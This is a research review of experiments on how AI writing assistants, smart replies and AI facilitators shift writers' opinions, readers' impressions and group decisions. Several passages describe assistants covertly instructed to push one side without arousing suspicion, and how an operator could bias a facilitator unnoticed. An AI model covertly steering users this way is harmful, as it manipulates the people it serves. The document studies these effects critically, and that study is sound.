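Bhat and colleagues wanted to know what happens between a suggestion appearing and the text changing. They recruited 19 people from the US and UK, who wrote about social media with an assistant that was secretly positive or critical. Immediately afterwards, each person watched a replay of their session while an interviewer paused it and asked what they had been thinking. People can misremember their thoughts or tidy them up, but the replay tied their answers to particular moments.

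Writers normally begin by recalling what they know and think about the subject. The assistant's suggestions often appeared before participants had finished recalling this, and were hard to ignore because of where they appeared in the text. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one participant said. "I'm reading the sentence."

Writers then decided whether to keep the suggested sentence, and many accepted anything they broadly agreed with or that didn't contradict their argument. Some took the polished prose as a sign of expertise. One person had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Two said that after a few good suggestions they had started pressing tab without reading to the end.

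Finally, writers adapted the text they had accepted by shortening it, swapping in words they used more often and adding examples from their lives. They usually kept the underlying idea. Some who rejected a suggestion argued against it, so the suggestion still determined their topic. Bhat and colleagues call the whole process reactive writing.

Suppose one of the seven pauses to remember how often A delivered late last year. The assistant suggests that A's prices are competitive. That is true, so she accepts the suggestion and adds that A gave her a discount in March. She has now written a paragraph in favour of A from her own experience, and she may never mention the late deliveries.

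The researchers looked for the same pattern in a larger sample of 1,291 writing sessions, 462 of them unaided. These sessions came from the 2023 experiment, so the analysis adds detail to its results but doesn't independently confirm them. A language model sorted the suggestions and the writers' text into 20 topics. Compared with unaided writers, people with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the positive one wrote more about global connections and about friends and family.

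People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had almost four times the odds of writing about it. For a topic that would otherwise appear in 20% of essays, that would mean about 50%. When only the words people typed themselves are counted, the odds were 1.65 times as high, which would mean about 29% instead of 20%.

Writers probably cause some of this association themselves, because autocomplete continues what they have already typed. A person who starts writing about bullying will get suggestions about bullying. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is not strictly causal. The difference between the positive and critical groups is better evidence, because participants were assigned to an assistant at random.

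### Other explanations

Saving effort probably doesn't fully explain why writers in the Jakesch experiment leaned towards the assistant's opinion. They were paid online participants, so some may have accepted suggestions they didn't believe in order to finish quickly, and those who took under 160 seconds did lean further. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), their posts differed from those of unaided writers by 0.38, compared with 0.29 for all writers. But the difference was still 0.20 among people who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time to write five sentences. Writers also composed 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

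Bhat and colleagues calculated that people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, because they spent much of the remaining time reading suggestions. Saved effort also can't easily explain why people gave different answers in the survey, where the assistant offered no help.

Another possibility is that people persuaded themselves by writing. Psychologists have long studied this by asking people to argue for something they oppose. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Students who wrote in favour of an unpopular policy, such as higher tuition fees, ended up with more favourable attitudes towards it than students who wrote on a neutral topic. Writing for a position can therefore be enough to move people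 towards it, even when no AI is involved.

Williams-Ceci mentioned three possible explanations for this. Under cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable when their behaviour contradicts their beliefs, and may change their beliefs to remove the conflict. Under self-perception theory, people work out what they think partly by looking at what they have written. The third explanation, biased scanning, is that writing for one side brings that side's arguments to mind.

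Dissonance should be strongest when people feel they chose to write, since otherwise they can blame the instructions. Vaidis and colleagues tested this by reminding some students that they could refuse. These students felt freer, but their attitudes were no closer to the essay's position than those of students who were simply told to write. In *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalysed the data using how free each student reported feeling, and found that only those who felt free had moved towards the essay's position. However, this feeling was not randomly assigned, and students who minded the policy less may also have felt freer to write about it.

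If Pauer and colleagues are right, autocomplete creates good conditions for self-persuasion because its users feel so much in control. But biased scanning seems to fit the interviews better. The writers mostly accepted statements they already agreed with, so they had little contradiction to resolve, but the suggestions changed which arguments came to mind. The autocomplete experiments were not designed to decide between these accounts.

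Participants might also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly. But when Jakesch and colleagues asked them what the study was about, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions, and the later experiments hid the main question among unrelated ones. The other comparisons also make this explanation less likely. People who read the list of arguments should have felt a similar pressure to agree, yet their opinions shifted less. Warning participants about bias nearly reveals the study's purpose, but it didn't change the result.

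### How long the effect lasts

Both sets of autocomplete experiments measured attitudes shortly after people finished writing. Dolan notes that it is still unclear whether the shift in attitudes would last for weeks, or whether repeated use would add to it. A shift that fades by the next morning would matter much less for a decision that takes a month.

The closest evidence comes from a pilot study in which Velez and colleagues gave 4,423 people access to a chatbot. Whenever social media came up, one version argued that it benefits mental health and the other gave a balanced account. People with the one-sided version moved 0.17 standard deviations towards its position. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and between 0.06 and 0.08 for some weeks after that. Nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, it was 0.03 and no longer statistically significant. The pilot was not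 preregistered, and participants talked with the chatbot rather than writing with its help. The results suggest that the effect of covert persuasion can outlast the conversation, but that most of it wears off.

The main experiment is also relevant, because an office assistant would try to influence its users repeatedly. For eight weeks, a chatbot argued against users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Attitudes moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, and the weekly surveys did not clearly show the effect growing. Users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than people with an unmodified version rated theirs.

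One reason for the tiny effect is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it mentioned. An assistant that helps write emails about suppliers would have an opening in every email. But lack of opportunity isn't the whole explanation, because people whose conversations offered more openings received over twice as many persuasive messages and were no more persuaded. So multiplying the half-point effect of one autocomplete session by the number of emails would be a mistake.

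### Writers at work

Unlike these participants, the seven colleagues know the suppliers, have to live with the decision, and have their names on the emails, all of which could protect them. In the interviews, people rejected suggestions that didn't match their experience, and a trained writer resisted the assistant throughout. Somebody who has dealt with A's late deliveries for a year would surely object to a sentence calling A reliable.

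That check works well against false statements but less well against true sentences that change the subject, because the writer's knowledge helps only if it comes to mind. Writers may also accept changes that they object to in principle. In their study of political texts, Röttger and colleagues found that writers generally disliked the idea of AI distorting how readers saw their opinions or emotions, but routinely preferred the AI's text to their own and endorsed it as reflecting their views.

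The assistants in the autocomplete experiments were also unusually biased. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported its assigned side. The researchers had to repeat the hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, because the model otherwise tended to support whatever the writer was arguing. An ordinary office assistant would therefore often help writers argue for the side they already favour. An operator who wanted to favour one side could copy the researchers' method, but an unintended slant would probably have a weaker effect than the experiments found.

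The format of the assistance also matters, because reactive writing depends on suggestions that interrupt a person who is still thinking. A colleague who writes a full draft and then asks for a tidier version has already recalled what they wanted to say, and can compare the two versions. Someone who types three keywords and asks for a complete email has recalled very little, and neither set of autocomplete experiments tested that case.

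Time pressure could offset some of the protection that expertise gives. The fastest writers in the 2023 experiment showed the largest shift, but nobody told them to hurry, so they may have already cared less. An employee with forty emails to answer may accept the first suggested sentence that isn't wrong, even if they care a great deal about the suppliers.

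## Experiments on people who read assisted messages

The seven colleagues choosing between suppliers A and B each read many more emails than they write. If an assistant makes one of them sound certain when she is hesitant, the other six may give her opinion more weight than she would herself. Röttger et al. call this distortion, which they define as a systematic difference between how readers perceive a writer from the writer's own text and from AI-assisted text. Between June 2025 and June 2026 they ran five studies of it, with 2,939 writers and nearly 20,000 separate readers.

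### Two paragraphs from the same writer

In the main study, 1,501 UK adults each rated their agreement with three political propositions from 0 to 100, such as that the country should make COVID-19 vaccination mandatory. For each proposition, they also listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. The researchers gave the rating, the bullet points or the paragraph to Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, which wrote another paragraph. The participants then edited the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and chose which version they would use to explain their view to someone.

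Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly in minor ways, and preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases. Convenience can't explain this preference, because they had already written their own paragraph. In about half of these cases, they said the AI's version reflected their opinion better. Bhat and colleagues found that writers feel in control because they can always edit, but most writers in this experiment left the AI's text unchanged. Leaving it unchanged isn't a problem in itself, since an accurate paragraph needs no editing.

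The researchers recruited 10,017 readers, who did not know that AI was involved. Each rated ten paragraphs on 29 attributes, including how clear the text was, how angry the writer seemed and how much education the writer probably had. The researchers compared ratings of the writers' own paragraphs with those of the AI-assisted ones, including any edits. They left out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own text, because those writers would probably not have sent the AI's version. Since every writer produced both kinds of paragraph, the results can't be due to differences between people who like using AI and people who don't.

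### How the writers came across

The differences were statistically significant for all 29 attributes. The table shows some of them, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| How the text or writer seemed | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Extreme in their opinion | +4.5 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Afraid | −0.7 |
| Open to changing their mind | −0.8 |
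| Disgusted | −3.5 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

Extremity here means distance from the middle, so the AI made people on both sides of an issue seem further apart. In the supplier thread, A's supporters would seem keener on A and B's supporters keener on B. That doesn't favour either supplier, but it could make the group look more divided than it is and a compromise seem less likely. The changes in emotion do favour one supplier, because a calmer and more optimistic tone helps whichever has drawn more complaints.

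AI assistance made readers' impressions of the writers less accurate, judged by what the writers had said about themselves, for instance about how confident they were. The researchers checked this because many people write badly, so an AI's paragraph might convey their opinion better than their own words do.

The distortion was smaller when the writer supplied more text. Across the 20 attributes that readers rated from 0 to 100, the average change was 10.5 points when the AI had only the writer's numerical rating, 10.2 when it had bullet points, 6.0 when it had a full paragraph to "improve", and 4.8 when it had one to "rewrite". So a colleague who drafts an email and asks for a tidier version should come across more accurately than one who types three keywords, though still not exactly as they would have in their own draft.

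### Hesitant writers change the most

AI assistance also made writers seem more alike. Ratings varied significantly less on 22 of the 29 attributes. For confidence, the standard deviation fell from 24.1 points to 20.5. Writers whose own paragraphs put them at the 10th percentile for apparent confidence gained 18.3 points, while those at the 90th percentile gained 2.6. Some of that gap is probably a statistical artefact, since low ratings that were partly bad luck would tend to rise the next time anyway. But the smaller overall spread suggests that the convergence is real.

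Readers use these differences to weigh opinions. If one colleague has dealt with A for a year and another has only looked at its website, the second will probably sound less sure. Once an assistant has edited both emails, readers may have to ask who knows A well. If the people who know least favour A, their opinions will count for more than they should, even though the assistant has no preference between the suppliers.

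### Warnings to writers and repairs to the model

Writers gladly accepted many of these changes. When the researchers asked how they would feel about AI making their writing seem clearer, the average answer was 81 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. The average was 35 for AI making their political opinions seem more extreme, yet they kept choosing text that had both effects.

The earlier writers might not have known about the side effects, so the researchers ran another study with 669 new writers and told all but a control group about them. A pop-up described the effects before the writers edited the AI's paragraph and again before they chose between the two versions. One group read about effects that writers dislike, such as seeming more extreme, another read about effects that writers like, and a third read about both. Like the warnings in the autocomplete experiments, the pop-ups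 had no reliable effect on how often people edited the text or preferred the AI's version. With fewer than 200 people in each group, the study could have missed a small benefit.

The researchers then tried to fix the model, focusing on how extreme it made writers seem. They used only bullet points as input, because the effect was strongest there. Without a fix, the AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. The researchers then added 113 words to the prompt, telling the model about the problem, explaining that most writers dislike it, and asking it not to distort the writer's stance. With this addition, the effect was 6.2 points, which was not a statistically significant difference from 7.4. Tsirtsis and colleagues had similar trouble when they told models to preserve a user's meaning.

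A more elaborate method worked better. The researchers trained two reward models, which predict how people would rate a text, on the ratings from the main study. One predicted what stance readers would see in a finished paragraph. The other used the bullet points to predict what stance readers would have seen in the writer's own paragraph. For each request, the AI wrote two sets of five candidate paragraphs. The system then calculated how much further each candidate was from the neutral point of 50 than the writer's own paragraph would have been:

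*excess = |candidate's stance − 50| − |writer's stance − 50|*

The system multiplied the absolute value of the excess by 0.688 if the candidate was too extreme or by 0.448 if it was too moderate, then picked the candidate with the lowest score. The weights reflect how many writers had objected to each kind of error. If the writer's own paragraph would have come across as 70, a candidate at 85 has an excess of 15 and a score of about 10.3. A candidate at 60 has an excess of −10 and a score of about 4.5, so the system prefers it. Because the formula compares only distances from the middle, a candidate at 30, which takes the opposite side, would get a perfect score of 0. Anyone adapting the formula for an office would need a separate check for reversals.

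This selection reduced the effect on extremity by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers preferred the AI's paragraph in only 48.8% of cases, compared with 58.9% without the selection. The selected paragraphs also did less to make writers seem confident, clear and knowledgeable, an effect writers had liked.

These qualities are hard to separate because readers' impressions of them go together. Writers who seemed more extreme also tended to seem more confident (a correlation of .60), clearer (.52) and more knowledgeable (.28). The more closely an attribute was correlated with extremity, the more the repair reduced the AI's effect on it. This is plausible because changing "A might struggle with an order this size" to "A will struggle with an order this size" makes the email clearer, more confident and more extreme at once. An assistant that keeps the "might" therefore gives up some of the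 clarity and confidence the writer wanted.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that AI developers have little incentive to make assistants less distortive. An employer has somewhat different incentives, because it pays the readers as well as the writers and bears the cost if its staff choose the wrong supplier. It might reasonably accept drafts that its staff like a little less in exchange for less distortion, provided it knows it has that choice.

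### Trust and persuasion

The last two studies tested whether distortion changes what readers do and believe. The researchers picked 400 pairs of paragraphs from the main study, each with one human-written and one AI-assisted paragraph by the same person. The AI had changed readers' impressions a lot in half of the pairs and very little in the other half.

To measure trust, the researchers had 802 people play a game with real money. For each paragraph, a reader received 20 pence and decided how much to give its author. They told the reader that the author would get three times the amount given and could return some of it, so giving more showed more trust. Readers gave AI-assisted writers 1.56 pence more on average. The difference was 0.58 pence when the AI had distorted impressions only a little, and 2.49 pence when it had distorted them a lot.

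In a test of persuasion, 7,996 people gave their views on political propositions before and after reading paragraphs about them. On a scale from 0 to 100, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the writer's position than human-written ones did. Low-distortion paragraphs had no detectable advantage, while high-distortion ones had an advantage of 2.87 points.

The researchers infer from this that distortion, rather than AI assistance as such, causes the gains in trust and persuasion. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for the gains themselves, because the AI had changed weak paragraphs the most. The high-distortion pairs therefore probably contain more human paragraphs that were vague or hard to follow, and almost any competent edit would have made those more persuasive. The measure of distortion also averages all 20 attributes, so it doesn't distinguish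 a paragraph that became much more informative from one that became much more extreme. These results therefore can't show whether an assisted email persuades a colleague by making the argument clearer or by obscuring the writer's doubts.

This kind of persuasion also moves readers towards whatever the writer already favours. It moves them towards A overall if A's supporters use the assistant more, or if their drafts were less convincing before the assistant's help.

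### Suggested replies in live conversation

When colleagues write to each other, an assistant can affect both sides of the exchange. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) studied this with smart replies in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*. They paired 438 people who did small online jobs through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each pair chatted by text for about seven minutes to agree on the three best ways the platform could deal with unfairly rejected work. This is closer to a workplace decision than most experiments in this field, since the participants did the same kind of job and had a stake in the subject.

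The researchers randomly assigned who had access to Google's smart replies, and nobody knew whether their partner had them. People chose how often to tap a suggestion, so differences between heavy and light users could reflect their personalities. The researchers avoided this problem by using the random access as a statistical instrument. A partner's access could affect someone only through the messages the partner sent, so any difference between people whose partners did and didn't have access must come from those messages.

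People rated their partners as more cooperative and felt closer to them when the partners used more smart replies. They also wrote back more positively, even in the messages they typed themselves.

Suspected use had the opposite association. People who thought their partner often used smart replies rated that partner as less cooperative and more dominant, and felt less close to them, regardless of how much the partner had actually used them. This is only a correlation, and a curt partner may have seemed more like a machine. People were also poor at guessing, with a correlation of .22 between suspected and actual use.

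In a second experiment with 291 pairs, some people received Google's suggestions, others received only positive or only negative ones, and the rest received none. Negative suggestions such as "I don't get it" made conversations more negative than Google's suggestions or the positive ones did. But Google's suggestions did not make conversations significantly more positive than having no suggestions. The differences in tone nearly disappeared when the researchers excluded the suggested messages from the analysis, which casts some doubt on the earlier finding that a cheerful partner makes people more cheerful.

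The experiment is stronger evidence that an operator could set the tone than that ordinary suggestions are too cheerful. In *Study uncovers a surprising discrepancy* (Dolan, 2023), Malte Jung, one of the researchers, similarly said that controlling the suggested replies gives someone partial control over how people interact. Smart replies made up only 14% of the messages in the first experiment, but today's assistants can write every message.

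### Whether colleagues would notice

Readers who suspected that an assistant had edited an email could discount some of its confidence. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested whether people suspect this by default. They asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex, who in one scenario was a colleague giving feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT had written all the emails, but they told some participants that Alex had written every word, some that AI had, and some that it could be either. The rest, as in everyday life, were told nothing about who wrote the email, and they rated Alex as favourably as the people who believed Alex had written it alone.

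Participants who read that it could be either were slightly more critical. Zhu and Molnar used their ratings to estimate how likely these people thought it was that AI had written the email. If *p* is that probability, then:

*rating when unsure = (1 − p) × rating if human + p × rating if AI*

On a scale where 0 is the overall average, the average ratings were 0.13 when people were unsure who wrote the email, 0.39 if a human wrote it and −0.94 if AI did. This gives a *p* of about 19%, and the figure for the colleague's feedback was almost the same. So even after a reminder, people thought the email was probably Alex's own work. Yet 46% of them had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. Molnar reports in The Conversation that people who often used AI were no more suspicious by default than people who never did.

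Knowing the sender might make readers even less suspicious. Participants guessed that 42% of Americans had ever used a chatbot for messages, but only 34% of the people close to them, including close colleagues. But someone who has read a colleague's emails for years may notice when a terse writer suddenly becomes eloquent. None of these experiments tested whether readers do. Research on AI-supported work has mostly studied the person using the tool, as Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, even though the recipient often can't see what the tool did.

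Some of the distortions in the political studies would hardly matter among colleagues. For example, AI made writers seem better educated and richer, but the seven already know roughly who earns what. Distorted confidence would matter more. Even people who have worked with someone for years have to judge from what she writes how sure she is that A can deliver by March, though they can also ask her, which the readers in these experiments could not do.

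### When the message is a warning

Tone may matter most when an employee warns a manager about a problem. Romney, Newton and Ulrich found in *Putting Out Burning Fires* that supervisors act on such warnings because the warnings create a sense of urgency. They did not study AI, and much of the urgency presumably comes from the problem itself. But if some of it comes from the writer's visible alarm, a calmer email could get a slower response.

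Some tools can remove that alarm almost completely. In *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy* (2025), the "Friendly" setting changed "Oh, my God! I've been cheated!" to "I'm feeling a bit disappointed and let down." The "Professional" setting kept the accusation, with "I have been deceived!" The user picks the setting, so they partly asked for the change. A manager who receives the "Friendly" version sees only mild disappointment and doesn't know about the setting.

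Office emails can change in the same way. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) compares emails that people wrote for workplace scenarios with AI rewrites. In one email about a return to the office, the human writer calls the company "very rigid". The same passage in Claude 3.5 Haiku's rewrite congratulates the employee on a newborn son and acknowledges that balancing work and family can be hard. The rewrite is kinder, but the employee may not realise how little room there is to negotiate.

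The average results from Röttger and colleagues suggest that AI assistance could make a warning more or less effective. Their AI-assisted writers seemed less angry, but also more confident and much more informative, and readers trusted them more. Editing might therefore help a rambling, hesitant warning about A but weaken a furious one. If editing also removes doubt, so that "A should probably manage, though we haven't checked" becomes "A should manage", nobody may check.

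Junior employees have the most to lose from a weakened warning. MacMillan, Hurst and colleagues studied 55 leaders and 214 of their employees in *Who says there's a problem?* (2020). Leaders were more likely to show interest in a warning when the employee ranked high but was not close to them. Employees who had a good relationship with the leader were less likely to send warnings. A good relationship with the leader therefore can't be relied on to make up for what an email leaves out.

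An assistant might still help some warnings get sent. In January 2003, after foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's wing during launch, the NASA engineer Rodney Rocha drafted a memo that called the decision not to seek more images of the damage "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)", according to Spaceflight Now. He discussed the contents with colleagues but never emailed the memo. The Los Angeles Times' *E-Mail to Columbia Discounted Danger* describes this as a moment of caution. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing the crew. An assistant could have offered Rocha a milder version that he was willing to send, though his managers might also have found that version easier to dismiss.

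## Experiments on groups with an AI facilitator

An AI system can influence the seven colleagues' decision without changing their emails. If they discuss the suppliers in a group chat, an AI facilitator can affect the outcome through the points it repeats, the people it calls on and when it suggests that everyone agrees. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 879 people, who worked in groups of three to divide a real $7,200 among nine charities.

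### Dividing money among charities

Each group went through three rounds. In each round, the members saw three of the charities, and each privately divided a budget among the three. They then had five minutes to discuss the split by text chat before each privately divided the budget again. The researchers combined these final splits to decide the donations and gave more weight to groups whose members agreed, so everyone had a reason to seek agreement.

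The first study compared three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini) in 68 groups. Their instructions were little more than to help the group reach consensus on an exact split. In the second study, each of 225 groups did one round without a facilitator and two with Gemini. Gemini summarised the discussion in one of these two rounds. In the other, it looked for problems such as a silent member or a hasty agreement, and usually responded with a question. Both sets of instructions required it to stay neutral and not introduce its own ideas.

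The researchers measured consensus with Krippendorff's alpha. It compares how much the members disagree about each charity with how much they would disagree if someone shuffled their percentages at random:

*alpha = 1 − (actual disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)*

The rescaled result is 100 for full agreement and 25 for chance-level disagreement. This score does not depend on where the money goes. Three people score 100 whether they all give a charity half the budget or all give it nothing.

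Discussion raised the average score from 52 to 81 without a facilitator, from 50 to 82 with an AI facilitator that summarised, and from 51 to 78 with one that asked questions. The facilitators made no statistically significant difference. They had little room to improve the results, because at least half of the discussions without a facilitator already ended in full agreement.

The facilitators did affect where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with the questioning facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. An even split among three charities would give each about 33%, so 5.5 points is a sixth of an even share. The fund still received $838, slightly more than a ninth of the money, so nobody looking only at the final donations would have suspected that a facilitator had reduced its share.

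Parisi and colleagues name only one charity that gained, the International Fund for Animal Welfare, which received more in the first study when Gemini was the facilitator. That result is weaker because the first study had no unfacilitated groups, and the comparison apparently uses those from the second.

### Possible causes of the shift

Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators gave unusual proposals more prominence by repeating them. In one discussion of two animal charities and one for orphans, a participant wanted a 40/40/20 split. Another had chosen 50/50/0 but said they could "definitely change". Gemini restated both proposals, and the first participant offered to go up to 50/50. Gemini then asked whether everyone would be comfortable with 50/50/0, or whether anyone wanted to argue for a "smaller symbolic percentage" for the orphans. All three participants accepted 50/50/0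 within about half a minute. They all preferred the animal charities and might have agreed on that split without Gemini, but describing the orphans' share as "symbolic" probably weakened the case for it.

GPT-5 mini was more direct. In another group, it proposed three ways to split the money before anyone had expressed a view, including one labelled "urgent need", which gave half to aid for Sudan. One participant replied "option b". The short instructions in the first study did not forbid such proposals.

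Repetition can explain why the larger shifts were on charities that people disagree about, but it explains the direction of the shifts less well. Repeating unusual proposals would only hurt the women's fund if most of them were unusually low. The larger shift also came from the facilitator that mostly asked questions, even though the one that summarised should have repeated more proposals. Perhaps people found it harder to give reasons for supporting the women's fund when asked, or perhaps Gemini's questions reflected something it had learned about these charities in training. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities.

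The shift itself also needs confirming. The researchers set out to study consensus, and they describe the analysis of individual charities as exploratory. Nine charities and two kinds of facilitator gave them 18 chances to find a difference, though a result this strong (p < 0.001) would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. But the comparison used only the splits people made after the discussion, so part of the gap may have existed before anyone spoke. Group members also influence one another, so a test that treats the three as independent will make a difference look more certain than it is.

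### Feeling included

Participants in the second study clearly preferred rounds with a facilitator. Many said this was because the facilitator made the discussion more inclusive, for example by making sure "everyone was heard". Parisi and colleagues checked this against the number of messages each member sent. Participation was about as unequal with a facilitator as without one, and people sent slightly fewer messages, 14 per round instead of 15.

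Counting messages is a crude way to measure inclusion, since a quiet member may feel included when a summary mentions their one point. But participants' ratings of how far they "felt heard", given right after each round, did not improve either, averaging 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with one. Parisi and colleagues also write that participants trusted the process more in the facilitated rounds, but the surveys had no question about trust, and satisfaction was the same with and without a facilitator.

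The models that participants liked best also wrote the most. In the first study, Gemini and GPT-5 mini each wrote more than 80% of the words in the average discussion. Participants preferred both to Claude Haiku, which wrote less than half as much. A company that chose its facilitator by staff preference could therefore end up with the one that leaves staff the smallest share of the discussion.

### Decisions with a right answer

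There is no correct way to divide money among good causes, so the charity study can't show whether a facilitator made anyone's decision worse. A standard psychology exercise called a hidden-profile task can, because members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each of them holds privately. Suppose everyone in the supplier group knows that A is cheap and has a good website, and each person also knows of one late delivery that the others don't. Each person then knows of two advantages and only one of the seven late deliveries. Sharing what they know would reveal all seven, but groups tend to spend their time on what everybody already knows.

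In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave a task of this kind to 138 groups of three, asking them to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each member saw six ratings per candidate, four shared with the whole group and two private. Participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings.

A third of the groups had no facilitator, a third had one that posted to the whole group, and a third had one that messaged each member privately. After each chat message, GPT-5 scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue against an emerging favourite. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, the system sent that type of message. It had no access to the ratings or information about which candidate was best.

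Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose the right candidate. With either kind of facilitator, 26 of 46 (56.5%) did. The odds of a correct decision were 2.69 times as high with a facilitator, which is a large benefit, but the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 6.28).

Some of the gain may have come from more agreement rather than better judgement. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and facilitated groups had more than four times the odds of voting unanimously. Groups whose members received private messages did not reveal significantly more of their private facts about the best candidate than unfacilitated groups, yet they chose correctly as often as groups with a shared facilitator. Córdova and colleagues suggest that private messages helped people act on the facts they had. The messages may also have helped persuade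 the last holdout, which is useful when the majority is right.

### Why more facts did not always help

A larger experiment, reported in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), found no such benefit. The researchers asked 281 groups of five to pick one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw a single message encouraging them to share what they knew, and others had a facilitator, either GPT-4o or an untrained human participant.

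With GPT-4o as facilitator, groups mentioned about three more of the 30 possible facts than groups without help. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39% of the groups without help. One likely reason is that GPT-4o addressed individuals by name in 68% of its messages, whereas the human facilitators did so in 25%. Some participants appreciated being named, while others felt singled out.

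But the groups with GPT-4o chose the best city only 23% of the time, compared with 31% for groups without help and 30% for those with a human facilitator. These differences were not statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that GPT-4o did harm, but it did not produce the improvement that Córdova and colleagues found.

The two experiments differed in several ways.

| | Córdova and colleagues | Alsobay and colleagues |
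|---|---|---|
| Group size | 3 | 5 |
| What members' own facts suggested | A different option for each member | The same wrong option for all |
| When the AI posted | When it rated a message as useful | Every 90 seconds and when addressed |
| Argued against an early favourite | Yes | No |
| Counted as correct | All members chose the best option | A majority reported choosing it |
| Correct without a facilitator | 33% | 31% |
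| Correct with an AI facilitator | 57% | 23% |

The members' starting positions are probably the most important difference. Alsobay and colleagues scored each city by adding a point for every good fact and subtracting one for every bad fact. With all the facts, the best city scored 6 and the runner-up 2. But on each member's own facts, the runner-up scored 3 and the best city only 1 or 2, so all five members began the discussion with a reason to favour the runner-up and no reason to object. In the hiring task, members had facts that favoured different candidates, so they had to argue.

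First impressions also seem to have affected how people used the facts that came up. If groups had simply added up the points that members mentioned, 63% of those with GPT-4o and 60% of those without help would have chosen the best city. Many groups of both kinds had enough information to do so but still picked another city. Their choices were more closely tied to what they had heard about the runner-up than about the best city.

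Differences between the facilitators may matter as well. One that argues against an early favourite might have made the five people reconsider, and GPT-5 is a newer model than GPT-4o. No experiment has varied these features one at a time. The seven colleagues already disagree about the suppliers, so their situation is more like the hiring task. A team that has used A for years without questioning it would be more like the groups choosing a city.

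A facilitator that argues against a group's early favourite influences the group, but it doesn't favour any particular option if it challenges every early consensus. An operator could make the same design one-sided by setting it to object readily when a group leaned towards option B and seldom when it leaned towards option A. Colleagues would struggle to notice this because each objection could still be sensible, and it would be even harder to notice if the facilitator messaged them privately. In the hiring task, people rated the private facilitator less favourably than the shared one, and one participant disliked that it "had different responses for every group member".

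### AI agents as ordinary members

A chat may also include AI agents, which take part much as a person would. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied them in a simple language game. In each of 40 rounds, the 24 members of a group split into random pairs, and the two partners each wrote one sentence describing the same abstract shape. The more similar their sentences were, the more they earned. They then saw each other's sentence and moved to a new partner. Over time, a group can settle on a common description even though nobody is in charge.

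The researchers varied how many of the 24 members were AI agents, all running the same Qwen model. To find out who had shaped the final vocabulary, they took the words that were still in use in each of the last five rounds. For each word, they then counted how often agents and humans had used it in the first three rounds after it appeared, adjusting for the size of each group:

*agents' score = agents' uses per head ÷ (agents' uses per head + humans' uses per head)*

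When a third of the members were agents, their average score was 60.7%. Chen and colleagues describe this as agents contributing 60.7% of the final words, but the adjustment means that 50% would be an equal contribution per head. An agent therefore used these words about one and a half times as often as a human did. Without the adjustment, agents would account for roughly 44% of the early uses, still more than their third of the group.

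The agents had this influence partly because they all came from the same model, so their first descriptions were much more similar to one another than the humans' were. They also changed their descriptions less from round to round. A person who met several agents would keep seeing much the same wording from partners who seemed independent. The seven colleagues would be in a similar position if all their emails went through one assistant.

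The content of the descriptions also changed. In the group with three agents, people settled on descriptions such as a sitting rabbit. When three-quarters of the members were agents, the group described triangles and squares instead. Most of its six humans went along with the final description, but the six agreed with it less than people in groups with few agents did. If agents in a supplier discussion had a similar preference for abstract language, "A left us without parts for a week" could become "supply continuity issues" in everyone's messages.

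These results are tentative. Each condition had only one group of 24, so one unusual group could explain a difference between conditions. The participants came from Chinese universities and wrote in English, which may have made them more willing to borrow an agent's phrasing. They also earned money for matching their partner's words, whereas the colleagues gain nothing by describing A in the same way.

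### Statements written for the whole group

Research on AI mediators began before models could keep up with a live chat. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

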